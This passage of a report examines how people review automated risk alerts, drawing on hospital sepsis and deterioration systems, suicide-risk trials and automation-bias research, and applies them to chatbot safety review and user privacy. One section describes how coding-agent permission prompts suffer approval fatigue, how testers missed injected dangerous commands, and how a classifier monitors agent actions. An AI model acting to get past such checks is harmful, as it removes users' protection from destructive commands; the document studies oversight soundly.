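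*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 53% when researchers excluded predictions made after a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The commentary concludes that the model had learned to detect clinicians' suspicions instead of the illness. This is plausible because the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. A chatbot detector could fail in the same way if it learned to detect the chatbot's own helpline messages instead of the user's distress.

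In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can tune on its own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Andrew Wong was also the first author of the 2021 test. To make the hospitals comparable, the researchers set each alert threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

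| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base rate of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Chance of ranking a sepsis patient above another patient | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

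The new version did better than the old one at every site. At the same sensitivity, the old version's precision was only 7% to 14%. But most of the new version's alerts are still false, and the base rate matters as much as it did in the earlier chatbot examples. The model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it most accurately at MetroHealth, but its precision was lower there than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

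The last row of the table makes the results look less impressive. The model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. Counting those patients as missed lowers the share of Michigan's cases the model caught from 60% to about 42%.

The person receiving the alerts also sees lower precision than the table shows, because the table counts each patient once, while the software calculates a new score every 15 minutes and can raise repeated alerts on the same patient. Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cuts the total substantially but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. The researchers suggest separating true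 alerts from false ones through bedside nurses or in team meetings.

The study did not measure whether fewer patients died. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente, a US health system, routes its software's alerts through a nurse before they reach the ward. It first tried its Advance Alert Monitor in two hospitals in 2013, displaying scores to clinicians on a screen, and changed the design before extending it to 19 more hospitals in Northern California. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the later version works.

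1. Every hour, software scans the records of patients on ordinary wards. It uses laboratory results, vital signs, existing illnesses and other data to estimate the risk that a patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care in the next 12 hours.
2. The software raises an alert when that risk reaches 8%. This produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients.
3. A specially trained nurse working remotely reads the patient's record. Ward staff do not see the score.
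4. If the patient may need attention, the remote nurse contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who carries out a structured assessment and calls the patient's physician. Rapid-response nurses work around the clock and have no regular patients of their own.
5. The physician decides what to do. The options include emergency treatment, a move to intensive care and a consultation about palliative care.
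6. The remote nurse keeps following the patient and checks that hospital staff complete the agreed steps.

Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time alerts associated with lower mortality* (2020) explains that the remote nurses are there to spare bedside staff unnecessary interruptions. These nurses have enough information to judge an alert and can reach a colleague who has time to see the patient, while few chatbot reviewers have either advantage.

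The 19 hospitals started using the system at different times between August 2016 and January 2019, so Escobar and colleagues could compare hospitals that had it with hospitals still waiting for it. They calculated afterwards which patients at the waiting hospitals would have triggered an alert.

| | With the system | Without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hospital stays that reached the alert threshold | 15,487 | 28,462 |
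| Admitted to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |
| Died within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% |

After adjusting for age, severity of illness and other differences, the researchers found that the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval, 10% to 22%). They estimated the absolute difference at 3.8 percentage points, or about one death avoided for every 26 patients who reached the threshold. They also checked whether the extra attention came at the expense of patients who did not trigger an alert, and found no increase in deaths among them.

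At the chosen threshold, the detector caught only 49% of the patients who deteriorated, and it could issue an alert when a patient's risk was as low as 8%. Kaiser's results suggest that a mediocre detector, which a company might reject on its accuracy figures alone, can be worth using when each alert reaches someone who can help. A better detector might have saved more people.

The study has two main weaknesses. First, Kaiser chose the order in which most hospitals got the system for practical reasons instead of at random. The researchers adjusted for trends over time, but something else could have improved at about the same time. Second, the researchers could not find the changes in care that might explain the lower mortality. Vital-sign checks and treatments were much the same in both groups, and they acknowledge that a broader change in hospital culture could be responsible. They did find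 that patients with the system were less likely to die without a referral to palliative care.

The other weakness, which matters more for anyone copying the design, is that the comparison cannot show how much the remote nurses contributed, because the waiting hospitals had neither the nurses nor the software. To measure this, Kaiser would have had to send the same alerts directly to the ward in some hospitals and through the nurses in others.

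Studies of other systems give only partial answers:

- Escobar and colleagues cite a study of an automated warning score that clinicians found frustrating because of excessive alerts. Front-line nurses largely ignored it, and neither deaths nor intensive-care admissions changed.
- They also cite a randomised trial that displayed alerts to clinicians. Patients went home sooner, but as many died.
- Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas in a British hospital where software relayed abnormal vital signs straight to a rapid-response team. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263.
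- *Implementation of Remote Patient Monitoring and Earlier CERT Activation*, from October 2025, looked at patients whom an emergency team had moved to intensive care. After a hospital introduced wearable sensors and new working procedures, deaths fell from 11.5% to 7.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant.
- NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial that assigned 74 hospital units at random, with about 60,000 admissions. Its software looked for warning signs in what nurses wrote in patients' records. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients.

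The last of these is the strongest evidence that a warning system can save lives, because units were randomly assigned to receive it. It also uses expert judgement differently, by training the software on what nurses have already noticed. The British study suggests that alerts can help without a separate reader if they go to a team whose job is to respond, but its simple before-and-after comparison is weak evidence. Overall, the case is stronger for giving alerts to people with the time and authority to act than for Kaiser's particular arrangement of remote nurses.

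### Confirming sepsis alerts within three hours

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, detects sepsis and alerts the doctors and nurses treating the patient, who record whether they think the patient has sepsis. In 2022 Adams and colleagues published a study of 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals whom the system had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics.

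*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that patient mortality, after adjustment, was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. This was a relative reduction of 18.7% (95% confidence interval 9.4% to 27.0%).

Quick review may not explain why those patients survived, because nobody assigned the quick responses at random. Staff who answer an alert promptly may differ from other staff in ways that also affect survival. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the example of an overwhelmed care team, which might leave an alert waiting and also provide worse care.

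An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose quick confirmation makes no difference to any patient's chance of dying. On quiet wards, 10% of sepsis patients die and staff confirm 80% of alerts within three hours. On overstretched wards, 20% die and staff confirm 40% within three hours. With 1,000 patients on each type of ward, 160 of the 1,200 patients with quick confirmations die, or 13.3%, compared with 140 of the other 800, or 17.5%. Quick confirmation would seem to cut mortality by almost a quarter. Adjusting for how ill the patients were would not fix this, because the difference in mortality between the wards could exist even if their patients were equally ill.

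The study could also understate the benefit of prompt responses if staff respond fastest to the patients who look worst, since those patients are more likely to die. The researchers adjusted for symptoms, severity and as much else as they could, so the result is reasonable evidence that prompt responses help. A hospital could test this more directly by phoning the ward about a random selection of unanswered alerts.

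TREWS also shows that clinicians will answer alerts if the alerts are good enough. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that the system raised 31,591 alerts across 469,419 patient visits over two years, about one for every 15 visits. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and did so within three hours for 73%. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. According to the same paper, with most other systems, either clinicians respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts or the hospital needs dedicated staff. The October 2026 commentary reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's alerts in 2023.

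This contrast fits the idea of alert fatigue, but the two systems differ in more than the number and accuracy of their alerts. The commentary emphasises that nurses and intensive-care doctors helped design TREWS. Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians at one of the hospitals, who cared less about how the model worked than about whether they could check its conclusions. Because of their feedback, the version at that hospital waited for a sign of organ trouble before raising an alert. The developers gave up some early warning so that a doctor at the bedside could see what the software had found.

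The hospital's previous system used simple rules. One physician called it "irritating" because it kept prompting for the same blood test even after the doctor had ruled out sepsis. Some clinicians worried that the better system would lead colleagues to stop assessing patients for themselves, which is a form of automation bias.

Results like these are still rare. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review from August 2025, found that only three of 11 studies looked at what happened in practice after an alert. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care. Faster antibiotics should help patients, but they are weaker evidence of benefit than fewer deaths.

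### Suicide-risk alerts in neurology clinics

If too many interruptions are harmful, a designer might avoid them entirely and put warnings where people can look at them when they choose. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested both interruptive and non-interruptive warnings at Vanderbilt University Medical Center's neurology clinics. Some neurological illnesses raise the risk of suicide, but these clinics did not ask every patient about it.

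When a patient checked in, a model used their medical records to estimate their risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. If the risk was 2% or more, the software randomly chose one of two alerts for the clinician. The interrupting alert opened a window. The passive alert put the words "elevated suicide risk score" in a side panel, and the clinician could open the same window by hovering over them. The trial ran from August 2022 to February 2023 and covered 596 visits.

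| | Interrupting alert | Passive alert |
|---|---:|---:|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to screen for suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The passive alert did no better than having no alert, and possibly did worse. A year earlier, without an alert, clinicians in the same clinics had documented an assessment for 8% of patients at similar risk. This may be because some clinicians left the assessment to the software, though the trial did not test that explanation.

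The trial is consistent with the evidence on alert fatigue because the clinicians saw very few alerts. The model flagged only 8% of visits, and the 71 clinicians received an average of about four interrupting alerts each in six months. An intensive-care nurse at the San Francisco hospital would have heard that many from a single bed in about half an hour. The trial shows that interruptions can work when they are rare, but it is not evidence that clinicians would have kept responding to dozens a day.

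The gap between the two rows of results also shows that the choice of what to count matters. Clinicians who saw the interrupting alert clicked to say they would screen 121 patients but documented an assessment for only 63. Some may have asked the questions without recording the answers, and others may have clicked to close the window. A company that counted clicks would report nearly twice as many assessments as the records show.

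The trial was far too small to show whether screening prevented suicide attempts, and the researchers found no recorded attempts in either group within 30 days. The model's average estimate of the risk was a little over 3%, which would mean about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Either the estimates were much too high for these clinics or the medical records missed attempts. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues had found in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (2021) that the model performed well outside psychiatric clinics but not equally well everywhere, and had recommended recalibrating it before using it in a new setting.

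A larger trial may provide more evidence about outcomes. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial*, from April 2025, describes a plan to introduce a suicide-risk model in stages for mental-health patients in three large US health systems. Screening there usually begins with a questionnaire and may stop if the patient skips it or denies having suicidal thoughts. A model that uses medical records could prompt a clinician to ask anyway.

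### What carries over to AI services

Several of these lessons apply directly to chatbot companies:

- Test the detector separately for each language, age group and product. The score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another.
- Give reviewers something they can verify. A risk score with no conversation behind it is like a sepsis alert before the patient has any symptoms.
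- Interrupt a reviewer for the few cases that cannot wait, and leave the rest in the queue. A dashboard that reviewers have to remember to check may work no better than Vanderbilt's side panel.

Kaiser's use of one nursing team for 21 hospitals should also suit AI companies. Escobar and colleagues doubt that many hospitals could afford this arrangement, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can spread the cost of a trained team much more widely.

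The hospital figures do not apply directly to chatbots, because danger is much rarer among chatbot users than among hospital patients. If Epic's second version kept its MetroHealth error rates but was used at the 0.07% base rate from the first section's example, its precision would fall from 20% to about 1%. Hospital studies therefore probably understate an AI company's need to filter alerts before people read them.

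Hospitals also know who their patients are. Kaiser's remote nurses can look up a patient's diagnoses, test results and wishes about resuscitation. A chatbot reviewer has the user's words, which may be fiction, and may not have their real name or location. If a hospital alert is ambiguous, a nurse can examine the patient and settle the question in minutes. A chatbot reviewer may never be able to find out what an ambiguous chat meant, so more decisions will be guesses, and a second reviewer reading the same chat won't necessarily help.

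An even bigger difference is that a chatbot service has no ward team. When Kaiser's software raises an alert, a rapid-response nurse is already in the building and a physician can start treatment. The nearest equivalents for a chatbot user are a helpline the user may not call, a friend with no training, and the police. Kaiser's alerts also give 12 hours' warning, so someone has time to read the record first, but a person describing a suicide plan may act much sooner. Adding expert reviewers to a chatbot service would copy the third of Kaiser's six steps without the three that follow it, and the hospital studies are no reason to expect that step alone to reduce deaths as much.

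A false alarm also harms a chatbot user more than a hospital patient. A patient who did not need help gets an extra visit from a nurse, while a chatbot user may have a stranger read their private messages and a relative learn about them. Patients come to the hospital for care and expect staff to watch over them, and the hospital's duty of care continues after someone closes the alert. What a chatbot company owes its users is much less settled. Unless the company assigns someone to follow up, as Kaiser does with its remote nurses, a reviewer can send a notice, close the case and never find out that nobody read the notice.

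## Helping reviewers judge cases instead of approving them by habit

Reviewers with a short queue, good training and the authority to act may still agree with whatever the software suggests. How often they do depends partly on the screen they work from and how the company organises their day.

### How a check becomes a formality

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong suggestion, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not point it out. For example, chat reviewers can approve a needless notice to a relative, or read the passage that the detector highlighted and miss a more worrying one earlier in the chat.

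Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured the effect of wrong suggestions on 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Their estimates improved overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct answer. A time limit on half of the images did not make these reversals more common, but under it the experts relied more on the AI and their mistakes were larger.

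People also agree more when disagreeing takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Some only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. The second group rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. Their overall accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. But the extra errors matter more when accepting a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it can when the suggestion is to notify a relative.

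A preselected "approve" button has a similar effect, because agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes several. Blame can add to this effect, because a reviewer who agrees with the software can point to its score if the case goes badly, while one who overrules it has to defend the decision alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, all of which a company can change.

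With chat alerts, reviewers may fall into the habit of dismissing cases rather than approving them. In the two-stage system described earlier, 24% of the alerts that reached reviewers were real, so a reviewer who dismissed every one would be right about three times in four. Habitual approval is more likely when nearly all of the software's proposals are right, as with a list of obvious spam accounts to ban. A screen that made dismissing a chat alert slower than approving it would replace habitual dismissal with habitual approval.

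### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

People sometimes catch a machine's mistakes in important work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect need investigation. From August 2016, software gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. It labelled the highest-risk ones "mandatory screen-in", but workers could still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approved.

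A fault then sent some of the data to the software as zeros, so workers saw the wrong score for some families. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and what the workers had done.

The workers did pay attention to the tool. After it was introduced, they sent 71% of the highest-risk reports for investigation, up from 58%. But they investigated only 66% of the reports that the screen labelled mandatory, and 57% of those that it labelled mandatory by mistake.

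The call workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. After a social worker visited the family, the county opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports it investigated, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the call workers had noticed real problems and did not just distrust the software.

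The researchers suggest three reasons for this. The workers could look up the original records, where the data were correct. They had learned to make these decisions before the score existed, and they were free to disagree with it. The researchers could not vary any of these conditions, so these explanations are plausible but untested.

The study shows workers compensating for bad inputs, because the "right" score was the one the software would have given with the right data. But a chat reviewer who sees only the message the detector scored has nothing to check it against.

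### When a person improves on the software

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In most of these experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion.

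The average combines two very different results. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that the same research team ran using the same screen and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
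| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, someone who can't recognise a fake review also can't tell when the AI has misjudged one.

Newer AI has not changed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI and found that people working with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job, but the studies being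 compared also differed in other ways.

Expertise reduces the harm from wrong AI advice but does not eliminate it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, found that people who saw a wrong AI suggestion made the wrong decision more often than people who saw no suggestion. When the AI was wrong and people saw only its label, tutors made the wrong decision in 66% of cases and online participants without a tutoring background did so in 75.5%.

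The Allegheny study does not contradict these results. It shows that workers noticed some errors, but it did not compare their decisions with those the software would have made alone. Workers could catch many bad scores and still overrule good ones. They also had records to consult, whereas participants in laboratory experiments often have only the information the AI has.

For chat review, this means that a person is most useful when they have more information than the detector. That is likely while most alerts are false and the reviewer can see the wider history. This may change for some kinds of case as detectors improve, so a company should compare reviewers alone, the detector alone and both together on cases that experts have labelled. It might still want, on ethical grounds, a person to approve every notice to a relative, but it would then know how much that policy reduces accuracy.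 The results on dividing the work suggest giving reviewers the questions the detector handles poorly, such as whether a story is fiction or whether contacting a relative could make things worse.

### Permission prompts for coding agents

AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, are the clearest current example of approval by habit. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

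A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because most commands are safe. To test whether people catch dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers thought was a coding study. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

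Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind "auto mode", which checks an agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so requiring both checks would have stopped 943, hardly more than the classifier alone.

The gap is too large to dismiss, even though the company was studying its own product and the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. People may be more careful with their own files. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions.

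A check this weak can be worse than none if it also delays help. In the second section's example with 90% precision, holding a notice for review was worthwhile if a mistaken notice did more than three times as much harm as a justified one did good. If the delay still destroyed a fifth of the benefit but the reviewer stopped only 13.6% of mistaken notices, the harm would have to be more than 13 times the good, even if the reviewer never stopped a justified notice.

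The same users are much more critical when Claude Code shows them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than safety, since a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command. But a plan also comes at a natural pause and concerns something the user cares about. A reviewer is more likely to think about one question that covers a whole case than about twenty separate alerts from the same person.

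### Approving every step or stepping in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by the time they have completed 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who have had around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

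Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are actively watching and step in when necessary. It argues that effective oversight requires people to be able to intervene when it matters, but not to approve every action. The Decoder is more skeptical in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

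Someone who has turned off the prompts can no longer object by refusing one, so some interruptions may replace refusals. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These figures show that people follow the work, but not that they would notice a dangerous command in time.

People also need enough time to step in. A user can stop an agent that is spending an hour on the wrong approach, but not one that deletes a database in a second. Anthropic's auto mode therefore uses a classifier to check risky actions before they happen, and goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes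 an engineer who uses auto mode for all of his coding but checks each item himself when Claude reviews a colleague's work on his behalf.

A chatbot company can divide its interventions in a similar way, supervising the helpline messages and approving each notice to a relative in advance.

### What the review screen should show

The screen should open with the flagged messages and enough of the surrounding conversation to make sense of them. Earlier alerts, previous interventions and the user's responses should be one click away. For a case like Allan Brooks's, the reviewer also needs to see several weeks of conversation. If a language model summarises that history, each statement in the summary should link to the original messages, so that the reviewer doesn't have to rely on one automated system to check another.

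There is a good argument for hiding the detector's score and recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the known remedies for automation bias. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) applies a similar rule in AI-assisted social science, requiring researchers to settle questions of method before they can see the results. The study did not measure how the rule affected their thinking.

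Hiding the score at first has limits. The pathologists in Rosbach's study made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, yet its figure influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own estimates did. Recording an early judgement still lets the company see when the score changed a reviewer's mind and whether the change was an improvement. Reviewers also know that the detector flagged the case, because it is in their queue. Mixing in conversations that raised no alert would make that clue less reliable, but strangers would then read more harmless chats.

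Reviewers still need to know how reliable the detector is. In the workshops that Faas and colleagues ran on AI-marked exams, some participants wanted to see how certain the AI was. The researchers suggest showing an average for each type of exercise, which may reveal the AI's strengths and weaknesses better than a figure for every answer. A chat screen could likewise show reviewers, for example, that about one in four alerts of a certain type is real.

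The choice of actions should be wider than "approve" and "dismiss". Herrmann describes a range of interventions, from rejecting a decision until new information arrives to modifying it or changing the threshold for future cases. A chat reviewer might be able to

- dismiss the case;
- have the chatbot ask the user a direct question or show a helpline;
- look at the case again at a set time;
- ask for a second reader or an expert; and
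- approve a notice, after editing it if necessary.

Reviewers should be able to answer "not enough information", because otherwise they have to guess. They should also be able to propose a new threshold but not change it alone. In Herrmann's industrial pump example, the operator first checks whether past warnings that proved correct would still have appeared at the new setting, and engineers could do the same with past alerts.

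The buttons a reviewer needs depend on what happens if nobody presses them. One workshop design had a button for changing a grade but none for accepting it, to discourage people from re-marking every exam. That suits an automatic intervention with later review, which stands unless a reviewer reverses it. It would be dangerous for a held notice, because doing nothing would count as approval. For held notices, reviewers should have to click either to approve or to reject, and the screen should preselect neither.

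*Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) proposes rules for deciding when a person must review a system's output. Its example is software that rewrites medication instructions in plain language. A person must review the text before release if it fails an automated check, contains a safety-critical passage or the software's uncertainty is high. The system records what triggered the review, the passage involved and the kind of expert who must resolve it. Supervisors look for checks that reviewers repeatedly overrule, since this may mean that a threshold is wrong. The design is sensible and the researchers have built it, but they have not reported any tests with users, so there is no evidence that it improves decisions.

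### One message on two screens

Suppose a user writes, "I've found a home for the cat and paid everyone back. After Friday nobody will have to worry about me." The user could be planning suicide or about to move abroad. They have named a trusted contact, and the detector proposes notifying that contact.

| | Poor screen | Better screen |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The flagged message alone | The conversation around it, with earlier weeks available |
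| Detector's view | "91% risk" in red at the top | Hidden until the reviewer records a judgement |
| Choices | "Approve notice", already selected, or "Dismiss" | Several actions, none selected |
| Reason | Only for dismissing | One sentence for either answer |
| Time | A countdown and the length of the queue | The deadline for this case |

On the poor screen, the reviewer can't tell the two meanings apart, so approving or dismissing the notice would be right only by luck. The reviewer will probably approve it, because that takes one click and fits the alarming number. A reviewer who has seen thirty false alarms that day might dismiss it just as quickly.

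On the better screen, the reviewer sees that the user asked on Tuesday about luggage for a Friday flight to Lisbon. Nine days earlier, at three in the morning, the same user wrote that they had hardly slept since a separation and that their family would be relieved to see them gone. The user may be at risk even though the flight is real.

The reviewer records "possible suicide risk, unclear", cites both messages and only then sees the score. The score is high but adds little, because the detector may not have taken the flight into account. The reviewer requests a second reader and has the chatbot ask directly whether the user is thinking about suicide and offer a crisis line. If the user says that a sister is meeting them at the airport and that they are not thinking of hurting themselves, the readers may decide against a notice. If the user doesn't reply by the deadline, the readers have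 to decide on the information they have.

The better screen shows the reviewer the evidence on both sides and offers a useful step to take before telling anyone else, though the case remains uncertain. The review also takes perhaps ten minutes instead of ten seconds, and the reviewer, a stranger to the user, reads much more about the user's private life.

### Written reasons and second readers

Reviewers should write a short reason for every held decision, whether they agree or disagree with the system. Beck's experiment suggests that requiring a reason only for disagreement would encourage people to agree, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends recording reasons for both. The reason should cite a passage from the conversation, since "looks serious" could be pasted into any case. For mild interventions that staff check later, reasons for a sample would be enough.

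Extra work does not always stop people from disagreeing. Allegheny's call workers needed a supervisor's approval to overrule a mandatory label, but they still overruled it about a third of the time. They were trained staff dealing with children's safety, so they may have had more reason to make the effort than people checking emissions data online.

A second reader is worth the delay when a mistake would be serious and permanent, or when the first reader is unsure. Suppose each reader stops 80% of false alarms but also wrongly stops 10% of justified notices. If both must approve a notice and their mistakes are independent, together they will stop 96% of false alarms and 19% of justified notices. The second reader prevents most of the remaining false notices but nearly doubles the number of people who wrongly get no help. When the readers disagree, it is therefore better to consult someone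 senior than to refuse the notice automatically.

The readers' mistakes will be independent only if they work separately. The second reader should not see the first one's answer, and neither should see the score before answering. Beck and colleagues point out that when the same machine suggestion has influenced everyone, their agreement can make the work look better than it is.

### Caseload, training and feedback

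The company should limit both how many cases a reviewer decides in a shift and how long they work. The Claude Code testers became less careful as prompts accumulated, but people answer a permission prompt in seconds, so the 50-prompt mark is a poor guide to how many conversations a person can judge well. A company can find its own limit by comparing reviewers' accuracy early and late in a shift. Participants in the Faas workshops also wanted reminders to take breaks or to finish after a certain time.

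New reviewers should begin by judging cases without the detector's help. The Allegheny workers had done so for years before the software arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would catch as many errors. In Rosbach's study, more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Occasional sessions without the detector's score could help reviewers keep these skills.

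Training should concentrate on mistakes that reviewers need background knowledge to catch. Beck's participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. A chat reviewer can easily see that an alert concerns song lyrics, but needs to know something about mania to worry about a cheerful user who has stopped sleeping.

Beck and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while the chance of a bonus made no clear difference. But sceptics rejected more correct suggestions too, so a company should not hire only them. It can instead show every new reviewer examples where the detector was confidently wrong, and some where the detector was right and a person missed the danger.

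Feedback is harder to arrange. In Allegheny, an investigator visited the family and the county recorded whether it opened a case, but a chat reviewer may never hear what happened. The feedback that does arrive is lopsided, because users who lose an account by mistake may appeal, while someone whose case a reviewer wrongly dismissed usually doesn't know the case existed. Reviewers who learn only from complaints will gradually become too reluctant to act, so they should also see experts' judgements on a selection of closed cases, including ones they dismissed. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, similarly treats human review as a safeguard that itself needs testing.

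### Private conversations and Project Lily

Giving reviewers more context means letting them read more of a private conversation. Reporting in September 2026 on OpenAI's Project Lily showed how little users may know about who reads their chats. The project's contractors read chats to improve OpenAI's models, not for safety review. Cox reports that they rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies, for instance to make it less flattering, and may read whole conversations.

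The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, though it acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Constantin adds that contractors sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can reveal past uses of the chatbot and where the person may live. OpenAI says in its description of its privacy filter that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers. A conversation can identify someone without containing a name, especially if it describes an unusual job or a family dispute.

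Cox's outlet, 404 Media, asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. The company did not answer before publication and later pointed to a help page. Constantin notes that the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that a company must inform people when it collects their data, even if later recipients could not identify them.

Safety review cannot copy Project Lily's privacy measures exactly, because somebody may eventually need to know who the user is. But the reviewer rarely needs a name to judge whether a message is serious. The screen can hide the name, contact details and exact location until the reviewer approves an action that requires them. It can also show the longer history in stages and record who opened each one and why. In the Lisbon example, the reviewer would need to see the flight and the message from nine days earlier, but not the user's medical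 questions from last year.

The company should also keep safety review separate from product improvement. A user may accept that a trained person will read a conversation about suicide in order to help, and still object to contractors using it to improve the chatbot's style. Retraining the detector on reviewers' decisions falls in between, since it serves safety but keeps the conversation in use after the case has closed. The company should explain each use in plain language where people will see it. Some users may then be less candid, but learning about these uses from a leak would give them a stronger reason to stop trusting the service.

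### Strain on reviewers

Checking a machine's work can be unpleasant even when the material is harmless. Participants in the Faas workshops said they felt frustrated, stressed, bored, tired and useless after 20 minutes of checking exam answers. Chat reviewers may spend months reading about suicide, abuse and planned violence, which is presumably much harder on them. Exhausted reviewers are more likely to accept whatever the system suggests.

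A company can take some precautions without waiting for better evidence. It can mix difficult cases with ordinary ones, rotate reviewers into training or policy work, offer confidential counselling and let reviewers hand over a case without giving a reason. It should not measure reviewers mainly by how many cases they close, because that penalises anyone who needs a break after a distressing case.

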